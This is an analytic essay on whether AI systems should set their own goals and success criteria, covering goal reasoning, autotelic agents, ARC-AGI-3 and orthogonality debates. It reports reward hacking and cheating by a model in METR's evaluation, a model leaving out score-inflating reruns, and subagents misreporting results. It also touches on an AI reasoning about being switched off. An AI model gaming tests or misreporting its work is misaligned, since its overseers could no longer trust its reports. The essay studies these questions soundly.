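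The study has other weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team also includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they acknowledge. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures, so a quirk of the setup is less likely to explain them. Newer models still have trouble with work that has no simple test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own everyday tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

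### Passing a test and missing its purpose

Repeating a training run until the score looks good is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system does well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. The hotel climate system got its perfect score by accident, when a guest opened a window, but a capable model can look for such loopholes.

The evaluation organization METR ran into this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated before. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how one counted the cheating:

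| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behavior. No one could tell from the tests alone which figure was right, because someone first had to decide what the tests were for.

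Reward hacking isn't inevitable. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' code and logs and found no significant case of it. The agents dropped attractive initial claims when the experiments didn't support them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every error. In the repeat experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, whereas in Epoch's study the same model didn't report the reruns that had inflated its score. This may be because Epoch set a number to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy a referee, but the studies differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

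### What an outside check has to supply

Outside feedback can be infrequent. The agent in the corridor gets a reward only at the exit, and from that it learns to score every cell. But it still needs some outside feedback to correct its scores. After someone bricks up the exit, the agent corrects them only because it keeps walking into the bricks. If it stayed away from C, it would go on scoring C at 1 indefinitely, and its scores for A and B would remain consistent with that error.

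The check also has to be independent enough to produce a different result from the system's own. Separate versions of Lean's kernel are useful because they are unlikely to share a bug, while a second copy of a language model offers less protection because it may miss the same errors as the first. An independent check must also measure the right thing. Epoch could discount the models' inflated scores because people read the transcripts and knew that the purpose was a better training method. For the same reason, people had to compare the theorem in Alpöge's files with the Riemann hypothesis before the kernel's result meant anything. Somebody also has to test the system's own evaluator on both good and bad work, or nobody can interpret its results.

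All of this is compatible with a system that designs its own criteria. The agents that adjusted their reward functions as they went along succeeded because the designer's reward kept correcting them. The evidence counts against a system whose criteria nothing outside it can overrule, because such a system cannot find out that its criteria are bad. Freeman's sentence leaves unclear whether he wanted systems to be that independent. The animals he took as his model are not, because natural selection eventually weeds out those that judge their own success badly. Albus had located an animal's criteria of success in natural selection.

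For AI systems, people have to provide the correction, and this is getting harder. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

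## Machines that choose what to pursue

In most of the examples so far, someone gave the system a task, such as a puzzle to solve or a conjecture to prove. Engineers have also built systems for situations where nobody is available to assign the next goal, and AI researchers have built some meant to find their own goals. The designers of all these systems fix some choices in advance and leave others to the machine.

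### Goals formed in response to surprises

*Goal reasoning* is the engineering of systems that create, rank, change and drop their own goals while running. Aha (2018) argues in *Goal Reasoning* that this is useful when a human operator is sometimes out of reach and nobody can list in advance the right goal for each situation. With a complete list, the system would only have to look up its next goal.

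The simplest well-known scheme is *goal-driven autonomy*, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced. The system makes a plan, along with predictions of what it should observe after each step. While carrying out the plan, it goes through a cycle:

1. It compares its observations with the predictions and notes any discrepancy.
2. It looks for an explanation of the discrepancy.
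3. It formulates a new goal if the explanation calls for one.
4. It ranks the new goal against the others and gives the winner to the planner.

Aha's group tested this cycle on a small underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to travel to a starting point, survey a region in back-and-forth lines, and return. Partway through, the researchers simulated an unexpected surface vessel. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it concluded that a vessel was in range and carried on, because no rule connected that explanation with a new goal. If it also detected sonar pings, it concluded that the vessel was hostile. It then set itself the goal of reaching a safe point, ranked that goal above the survey, and stayed at the safe point until the pings stopped. Then it resumed the survey.

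The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. Retreating was not a subgoal of the survey, since it interrupted the survey. But engineers had written the rule that the vehicle should retreat in response to pings and give retreating a high priority, and they counted a trial as correct if the vehicle followed that rule. The results therefore show that the cycle works reliably in simple scenarios, but not that the vehicle has good judgment about goals.

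EISBot, a program that plays the war game StarCraft, shows how much designers can fix in advance. *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010) gives an example in which the program spots an egg that will hatch a unit able to make itself invisible, infers that the opponent is building such units, and adopts the goal of building detectors. EISBot's rules allow for five types of discrepancy, seven explanations and four kinds of goal: carrying out a strategy, expanding, attacking and retreating. The opponent's moves influence which goal EISBot adopts and when, but it cannot adopt any other kind of goal. EISBot won 73% of 300 games against the game's built-in opponents and 37 of 100 games against people on a competitive server. Weber and colleagues didn't test it without the cycle of explaining discrepancies and choosing goals, so the win rates don't measure how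 much the cycle helped.

Better evidence on that comes from a later system by Aha's group, which controls simulated fighter aircraft in four-against-four battles. It beat a version of itself with simpler substitutes for its main components by 127 wins to 50. The full system changed its goals about five times as often as a version that reacted only to incoming missiles. The substitutes replaced more than the goal reasoning, so the new goals can't explain all of its advantage. The designers also chose the "desires" from which the system builds its goals, such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy's movements. A goal is a preferred level for each desire, so a new goal is rather like a new collection of set points.

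Writing rules for choosing goals takes a lot of work, and the rules don't help in situations their writers didn't foresee. In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) had an agent learn from an expert instead, with a program playing the expert. The agent controlled ships in a Navy training simulator and learned, for instance, to seek shelter when it saw signs of a storm. It could ask which goal to select when it was unsure, and the expert could criticize its choices, so the expert still set the standard for a good goal. After five training runs in one scenario and 15 in another, the agent reached 90% of the performance of an agent with handwritten rules. But if the expert never criticized its choices, it sometimes failed catastrophically, because it had no other way to correct a wrong assumption it had made early on.

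Researchers are still developing these methods. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) presents an architecture that generates new operational goals by breaking down higher-level objectives, and reformulates them when events don't match expectations. This is very close to Freeman's subgoal demand. *R-HTN* (2026) covers agents with built-in directives that can conflict with a user's task. One type of agent repairs its plan to achieve the user's goal without violating a directive, such as one against entering a forbidden zone.

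### Switching goals without a goal module

Molineaux and colleagues reported that every component of their agent was necessary for its performance. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, call this weak evidence that goal reasoning is useful, because an engine built with a carburetor stops working without it, but other engines run without one. McKenney and Ruml propose giving the system a single goal, to minimize cost, and leaving everything else to a good planner.

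The test was a game on a seven-by-seven grid, in which a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The penalty is 1 for moving the Navy ship, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship, and 80 for losing a cargo ship, which is twice the penalty for losing the Navy ship. Before each move, the planner generates 30 versions of the world that fit its observations, with submarines in different places. It simulates five steps ahead in each version and picks the action with the lowest average penalty.

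Suppose a move would prevent a hit on a cargo ship in 3 of the 30 imagined worlds and make no difference in the others. Staying put then carries an average penalty of 2 and moving a penalty of 1, so the ship moves. If the danger exists in only one of the 30 worlds, the average penalty for staying put is about 0.67, so the ship stays. Over many such decisions, the Navy ship started to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal. In another example, the ship stayed still because it believed there were no submarines, then changed its behavior when two cargo ships were attacked.

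Across 200 random worlds, the planner had lower costs than ships that followed a fixed patrol route or reacted only after an attack. McKenney and Ruml say it works just as well as goal-driven autonomy, but the experiment doesn't establish this because they didn't run a goal-driven agent in their game. It shows that a system can appear to switch goals without a part that formulates or ranks them. The designers still set the planner's priorities, but they did so through costs, where other engineers write goal rules. If they had made the Navy ship more valuable than its convoy, the planner would have had less reason to risk it.

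### Choosing rocks on Mars

A Mars rover often has to act before anyone can tell it what to do. After a drive, pictures of its new surroundings may not reach Earth until shortly before scientists plan the next day's work. In the meantime, the rover can aim its laser in a preset direction, but it will often miss the most interesting material.

AEGIS, a program from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), lets the rover choose a target itself. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains that the software takes a photograph, finds sharp edges and tries to join them into closed outlines, many of which are rocks. For each outline it measures properties such as brightness, shape and distance. It discards targets that are too small or too far away, or that would require pointing the instrument near the sun or firing at the rover. It then ranks the rest by how closely they match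 a profile set by the science team. The laser turns a tiny amount of the top-ranked rock into plasma, whose light reveals what the rock contains.

NASA JPL reports that in its first year on the Curiosity rover, AEGIS picked the kind of target scientists preferred more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from blind pointing. Over the first four years, it did so more than 86% of the time, compared with less than 20% expected from blind pointing. The average number of laser shots per Martian day rose 22%, from 255 to 311. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had chosen 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for its successor, Perseverance.

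The scientists set the profile of a rock worth examining, and they can change it before each run. AEGIS only selects the rock in view that fits the profile best. One rock it selected had the highest chlorine concentration the instrument had ever measured. AEGIS ranks rocks by their appearance and location, so it could not have selected this one for its chlorine. The science team recognized the result's importance and planned a follow-up campaign. A geologist at the site might have dropped the day's profile and looked for more chlorine-rich rocks.

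### Motives that need not serve a reward

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, questioned the assumption that every motive must serve some reward. In his alternative, *architecture-based motivation*, a mechanism inside an agent could respond to an event by producing a goal, much as a puff of air makes a person blink without weighing any benefits. Evolution might preserve the mechanism because such goals tend to help, but the agent need not expect or receive any reward for achieving them. Singh and colleagues explained curiosity as a reward that evolution built in, whereas on Sloman's view a child could acquire the goal of finding out what is in a box without any reward signal.

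Luc Beaudoin, a cognitive scientist, worked on designs of this kind in his 1994 dissertation. His recent essay, *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, distinguishes *derived* goals, which are subgoals, from *top-level* goals, which come from the agent's own motivational machinery. When someone plans a trip to visit a loved one, buying a ticket and packing a bag are derived goals, and the visit itself is the top-level goal.

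In Beaudoin's account, motives come from *motivator generators*. An agent has many of these running at once, responding to different things, such as an unanswered e-mail or a flaw in an argument. Each new motive gets a level of *insistence*, which determines how strongly it competes for attention. Filters keep out motives that are not insistent enough, so the agent can continue what it is doing. Slower processes then assess the motives that get through, and may adopt, postpone or drop them. A motive's insistence can differ from its importance. A person may consider losing weight very important but hardly ever think of it, while an intrusive thought that the person has no wish to act on can keep coming back.

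Beaudoin imagines a household robot that is vacuuming when its owner collapses. The robot generates a new top-level motive, to summon medical help, which interrupts the cleaning. This motive need not be a subgoal of a stored goal to keep the owner safe, because a generator can respond to the collapse directly. The underwater vehicle already worked in much the same way, with a rule that responded to sonar pings by producing a goal with a priority. So generating a top-level goal in this sense doesn't require much intelligence.

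Beaudoin's design is more ambitious because its generators can change. For example, becoming attached to a person gradually alters existing generators and creates new ones, so one starts to notice and worry about different things. A designer would still have to supply the first generators and the ways experience can modify them, as evolution did for people. The household robot is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how well such a design would perform.

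Beaudoin thinks many current AI systems can derive subgoals from a prompt but cannot generate and manage their own top-level motives. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly finds that prompts, preset objectives or reward functions drive the behavior of most current systems.

### Practicing where progress is fastest

Some learning systems constantly set themselves new goals in order to practice. Researchers call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". A child does the same when she spends an afternoon learning to stack blocks though nobody asked her to.

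An autotelic agent has to decide what to practice. It learns nothing from goals it always achieves, and nothing from impossible ones. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and others therefore proposed that an agent should follow its *learning progress*, which means practicing whatever it is currently getting better at fastest. In 2019, Cédric Colas and colleagues built this rule into CURIOUS, an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. It chooses goal type i with probability

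p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|

Here N is the number of goal types, and ε is the share of choices that the agent makes at random. LP_i is the learning progress on goal type i, which is the success rate in recent attempts minus the rate in slightly earlier ones. With four goal types and ε set to 0.2, the choices might look like this:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Chance of practicing it next |
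| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touch a cube | 98% | 98% | 0 | 5% |
| Push a cube to a mark | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 69% |
| Stack two cubes | 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 21% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

Once the agent has mastered pushing, its progress there falls to zero and it spends more time stacking. Because the rule ignores whether progress is positive or negative, the agent also returns to a skill it is losing. CURIOUS both moved on to harder goals over time and went back to ones it was forgetting.

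The rule is less reliable when success depends partly on chance. Suppose a goal depends on a coin toss, and the agent compares its last 20 attempts with the 20 before. The two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, although there is nothing to learn. In the table, that would make the coin toss look more promising than stacking. Comparing more attempts reduces the problem but makes the agent slower to notice real progress.

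CURIOUS chose what to practice, and when. Its designers supplied the types of goal, a test of success for each, and a rule that favored goals on which it was making progress. In 2020, Colas and colleagues introduced IMAGINE, an agent that relied less on its designers for the first two. It learned what success looks like from a simulated partner's descriptions of what it had just done, then recombined the phrases into goals the partner had never mentioned. After hearing about growing animals, for instance, it could try to grow a plant. IMAGINE comes closer to the criterion demand than CURIOUS because it learned its tests of success, though it learned them from the partner's descriptions.

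### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. A single model acts as both the proposer, which makes up programming exercises, and the solver, which tries to solve them. In the three types of exercise, the solver has to predict a small Python program's output from its code and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

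A *code executor*, which simply runs the programs, connects the two roles. It rejects a proposed exercise if the program crashes, uses forbidden functions or gives different outputs for the same input. It also produces the correct results and checks the solver's answers against them. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

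- If s is 0 or 1, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − s.

If the solver gets an exercise right in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. It earns 0.125 for seven successes, and nothing if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Unlike a reward for learning progress, this one rewards difficulty whether or not the solver improves. If a program scrambles a number so thoroughly that the model can't follow it, then prints one of eight values, a solver that guesses will be right about one time in eight. One success in eight earns the proposer 0.875, the most it can earn with eight attempts.

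People gave the model no exercises apart from one trivial starting program. Training still raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard tests by about 10 points, with gains of 5 points in coding and 15 in mathematics, even though the model had practiced only on code. The gain was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model and larger for one with 14 billion. But when Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, another 7-billion-parameter model's average was just 1.4 points lower than when they trained both. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from solving checked exercises rather than from learning to choose better ones.

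Zhao and colleagues chose the programming language, the exercise types, both reward rules and the executor, and they started from a model trained on a great deal of human writing. The executor matters most, because it means the model doesn't mark its own work. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published a few months later, shows that a system that writes both the questions and the answer key can end up training on its own mistakes. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each of them many times, and the most common answer counted as correct. The models improved at first, but as the questions got harder, the share of these answers that really were correct fell from 79% to 63% by the third round.

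### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small video games that come without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the developers hide each game's aim. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and don't use conventions such as green for "go". Their public names are four-character codes, since a descriptive name might give players a clue. Each game's first level is easy so that players can learn the basics by trying things, and later levels combine what they have learned.

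For every game in the test, at least two out of ten testers who had never seen it before finished every level. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a fairly efficient human needs. For each level, the foundation divides the human's number by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more in the total score.

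The scoring is meant to discourage blind search, which had done well in a preview of the test. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single preview game. The winning entry learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried many of them in case some led to a win. It finished 18 levels, so a system can evidently reach a hidden goal without working out what the goal is.

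When the test launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that by October, software that researchers had built around language models performed well on the test's public games.

A model's score can depend heavily on the software used with it. In the ARC Prize Foundation's early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% both ways. Such software can contain some of its builders' understanding of the games, so the official ranking uses the same short prompt for every model and no added tools. The ranking also leaves out the public games, which are easier than the ones the foundation keeps private.

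One ability the foundation tests is "goal-setting", which it defines as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". The games require something narrower. The official prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. A developer has already programmed the winning condition, and the player has to discover it.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe goal-directed behavior as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests whether a system can understand and achieve an objective that someone else formed. Suppose a level ends when every blue block stands on a gray square. A player who thinks the aim is to remove the blue blocks has made a mistake, and the level will not end until the player corrects it. A player who understands the rule but prefers to arrange the blocks in a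 pretty pattern has chosen a goal, but will score zero.

Players have to set many subgoals along the way. They may press a key just to see what it does, or take a block to a corner to test a guess about the rules. They also need a provisional standard for judging whether they are getting closer to winning, and nobody gives them one. If the standard is wrong, further play eventually corrects it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* presents recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, matched with their actions, which should make it possible to follow how such guesses change. A model that wins these games efficiently therefore meets the requirement to set its own subgoals, and it devises at least a working version of its success criteria.

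A test of whether a system can choose its own goals would have to leave open which outcomes count as success. This would make it hard to score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, can compare models with people only by counting the actions they take to reach the same outcome, but in an open-ended test they might pursue different ones.

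## Whether intelligence includes choosing goals

A test like ARC-AGI-3 has to fix what counts as winning before it can compare players. Most definitions of intelligence similarly cover only how well a system reaches a goal and leave open where the goal comes from. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes an early version of this idea from Aristotle: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." Critics object that deciding what to aim at is also part of intelligence, and perhaps the main part.

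### Skill at reaching goals

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Ten of the 18 definitions by AI researchers mention goals or ends, but none of the ten requires a system to choose them. H. Nakashima's definition comes closest to Freeman's demand that a system set its own success criteria. It describes intelligence as the ability to process information properly, by criteria that "are not predefined" and that the system acquires along the way.

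Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. In the formula, an agent is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, regardless of how it works inside. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

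Suppose, to keep the sum short, that there are only three environments:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very simple | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Simple | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complicated game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist plays the game perfectly but scores about 0.001, while the generalist is mediocre at everything and scores about 0.078, roughly 80 times as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also gets a very low score because it is a specialist.

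Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, even though a polynomial can produce the same four numbers followed by 58. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real agent, because no program can work out K for every environment. The formula is a theoretical definition, and a usable test would have to approximate it.

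The agent needs a way to learn what its goal is. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal in, but that would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs and cats, which don't understand language well enough. They therefore used reward, which the agent receives from the environment along with its other observations. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but in a broader sense its goal varies, since one environment may reward it for winning a game and another for solving a puzzle.

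They recognized that this is a simplification. The pain of touching a hot stove comes from a person's own body, so reward arguably belongs inside the agent. But an agent with complete control over its reward "could simply give itself constant maximum reward", which would make the measure meaningless. They thought it would be most accurate to have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent, but they made this system part of the environment for simplicity. Similarly, a system that could adopt any success criterion could succeed just by lowering its standards.

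The formula also penalizes agents for having other goals. An agent that works out what brings reward but decides to do something else gets the same score as an agent that never works it out. Similarly, a student who knows all the answers but hands in a blank exam because she would rather go swimming gets zero. The formula measures performance, which reveals the ability described in the verbal definition only if the agent wants the reward.

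John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength and money, which also help people achieve goals. Richard Sutton, who had argued in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001) that AI systems should take over more decisions from their designers, endorsed McCarthy's definition in a 2016 note. He added that a system has a goal if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. By this definition, a thermostat has the goal of keeping the house warm for a homeowner, but has no goal for someone repairing it, who needs to know how the parts work.

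On this account, whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is observing it, so the question of whether the goal is really the system's own hardly arises. Oddly, this also means that a chess program can lose its goal, from its programmer's point of view, just because the programmer comes to understand it better, even though it plays exactly as before.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out how to achieve a given end. From this he drew his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a planner that knows how factories work can use this knowledge to make as many paperclips as possible or to prevent anyone from making them.

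The orthogonality thesis implies that a very capable system could keep a pointless goal indefinitely. That is a claim about which minds are possible, even though the thesis may seem true by definition if "intelligence" means instrumental reasoning. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people switch between this claim and a stronger one that makes hostile AI seem likely. Bostrom's arguments mostly support the weaker claim. For example, he pointed out that an intelligent social animal may care about loyalty or reputation, but an artificial mind need not. This doesn't tell us how often the minds people actually build will care about them.

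### The objection that a given goal limits generality

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out its most general part. They say that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that intelligence starts "much earlier – in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved." A system that is given its goals can show only how well it solves problems that someone else has identified.

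They anticipate the reply that a system could be given a universal goal covering all the others, and they call this absurd because any action that serves some goals works against others. A robot that moves a chair to the left side of the room makes things worse for every goal that requires the chair on the right. An agent therefore needs a particular perspective before it can act intelligently. In their view, it may acquire that perspective gradually, through a process that is itself a kind of intelligence. They compare this to the way babies learn to talk, even though nothing they say is clear at first.

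The argument against a universal goal doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up results from many environments, each with its own rewards, and doesn't require an agent to pursue them all at once. The objection about forming problems is harder to answer. Defenders could say that some environments reward an agent for finding good problems, as a laboratory might by promoting scientists whose questions turn out to be fruitful. But then the laboratory has decided what counts as fruitful, and the scientist's search for problems is a means to promotion. Weinbaum and Veitas want to include cases in which nobody has yet decided what counts as fruitful.

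Weinbaum and Veitas also object that the definition treats the environment as already given. They argue that goals can emerge while agents interact, so a definition that begins with a fixed goal misses how the goal arose. For example, two people might start a band without knowing what kind of music they want to play. Each responds to what the other does, and after a year they have a style that neither had in mind. It would be artificial to describe the first rehearsal as an attempt to reach that style.

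Their alternative, open-ended intelligence, is the process by which a system comes to distinguish itself from its surroundings and acquire goals. They admit that the concept "can never be spoken of clearly", which makes it difficult to use. It gives engineers no way to recognize more or less of it, and it includes processes of self-organization that most people wouldn't call intelligent.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that a general intelligence must be free to set its own standards and to disobey. Freeman required less, since he let the builder choose the ultimate goal.

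Some freedom of this kind is useful. Suppose an astronomer asks a machine to predict the position of Mars by finding the best combination of circles. If the machine can only improve the circles, it will never propose that Mars moves in an ellipse. To make that discovery, it has to reject the standard it was given, but it can do so to serve the higher goal of predicting where Mars will be, which the astronomer also set. The example therefore supports the freedom to revise intermediate standards, and even to disobey a particular instruction, but it doesn't show that a general intelligence must be free to abandon the higher goal.

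### The credit argument

Another reason for requiring machines to set their own subgoals and criteria is that otherwise their intelligence seems to be borrowed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choosing good subgoals and success criteria takes intelligence.
2. The designers of this machine chose them, and the machine only carries out their choices.
3. The intelligence in a piece of behavior belongs to whoever made the choices behind it.
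4. Therefore the intelligence in the machine's behavior belongs to its designers.

Engineers have made parts of this argument in different forms. The task force that the IEEE Control Systems Society set up in 1993 included one version in the second of its alternative definitions. Many learning controllers organize their knowledge of their own behavior to meet a control objective. If a system does this autonomously, according to the definition, "intelligence becomes a property of the system, rather than of the system's designer." The objective can still come from outside, because the intelligence is attributed to the system for working out how to meet it.

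Thomas Whalen applied the idea to animals in a June 2000 letter in *The Preliminary Discussions*. He wrote that an insect's behavior shows only the learning of its genome, just as a thermostat's shows only the learning and intelligence of its designers. A mouse also learns for itself, as does a simple neural network, but he still attributed the network's goals and intelligence to its designers. He wrote that dogs, cats and especially primates seem to have goals beyond those instinct gives them, and asked whether any existing machine had goals of its own.

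He didn't say that a machine needs them to be intelligent. A few weeks earlier, he had proposed calling an autonomous machine intelligent if its unpredictable actions tend towards "the goals for which the system was constructed". He added that if designers can specify all of a machine's behavior in advance, the intelligence is in "the design team". Meystel, replying to the June letter, said he had to prescribe his robot's goals and features himself because he couldn't wait for it to develop them, and that doing so gave him joy.

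Sutton (2001) reached a similar conclusion for a practical reason. He wrote that in AI "it matters how the system was made", because a system that relies on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can keep in their heads. This is a prediction about which systems will improve, and it could be right even if questions of credit have no answer.

Game-playing programs show where the credit argument works and where it fails. Sutton describes early chess programs whose programmers wrote rules for what to do in each kind of position. Deep Blue searched for its own moves but used a scoring function that people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, improved its own scoring function.

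| Player | Source of the moves | Source of the standard for a good position | Source of the winning condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early rule-based chess program | Programmers' rules | Programmers | Rules of chess |
| Deep Blue | Its own search | People who tuned its scoring | Rules of chess |
| TD-Gammon | Its own choice | Its own learning | Rules of backgammon |
| Human chess master | Her own thinking | Experience, teachers and books | Rules of chess |

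The argument applies best to the early programs, because their programmers did most of the thinking. For Deep Blue, the second premise is only partly true. Its designers chose how to score positions, but they didn't choose its moves, and they couldn't have beaten the world champion themselves. It seems reasonable to credit them with the scoring function and the program with finding the moves.

The last column is a bigger problem for the argument. A chess master didn't decide that checkmate wins, and she learned much of what she knows about good positions from other people. If the credit for her play went to whoever set its criteria, her intelligence would belong to her teachers and the inventors of chess. Teacher and pupil also don't have to divide the credit, since both can be brilliant.

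Instinct raises a different problem because it has no designer. A spider can spin a web without ever having seen one. Natural selection produced the method but doesn't think, so the third premise implies that the credit belongs to something without intelligence. Whalen noticed this difficulty and said that whether the genome's learning is a form of intelligence is a metaphysical question.

We can avoid the problem by asking what the individual works out for itself instead of who deserves the credit. One test is to change the situation in a way that neither evolution nor a designer prepared for. Deep Blue passes when it meets a chess position nobody has seen before, but it would fail if someone changed how the knight moves and didn't reprogram it. A human player would adjust within a few games.

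This version supports, as a matter of degree, the demand that systems set their own subgoals, because a system that works out more of its subgoals will cope with more kinds of change. It gives much less support to the demand that systems choose their final goals. A crow that works out how to open a latch to get food has acted intelligently, even though it didn't choose to want food.

### Two senses of intelligence in arguments about AI risk

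Chandrasekaran warned the NIST board that people often slide between two senses of "intelligence" without noticing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring a similar charge against a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
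2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

One argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, since its goals might conflict with human survival. Müller and Cannon accept both of its premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise, superintelligence means far exceeding people in almost every cognitive domain, which they call *general* intelligence. The second premise, Bostrom's thesis, concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

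They then try each sense in both premises. If both mean general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so a system that far exceeds people in general intelligence should be able to do so too. If both mean instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful, because a system that only looks for good moves in Go poses no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it has to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worthwhile, and they call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

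Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general keeps redefining the problem as the situation changes, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. But winning the war is still her goal, so she is revising only a subgoal, which a system can do with instrumental intelligence alone. The line between reconsidering a means and reconsidering a final goal is therefore less arbitrary than they suggest.

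The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the risk argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both of its premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but says it needs a criterion to decide whether another goal is better. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the better one will usually be the one it already has.

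He allows for exceptions in which a system changes its final goal by purely instrumental reasoning. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer would then rewrite its own goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

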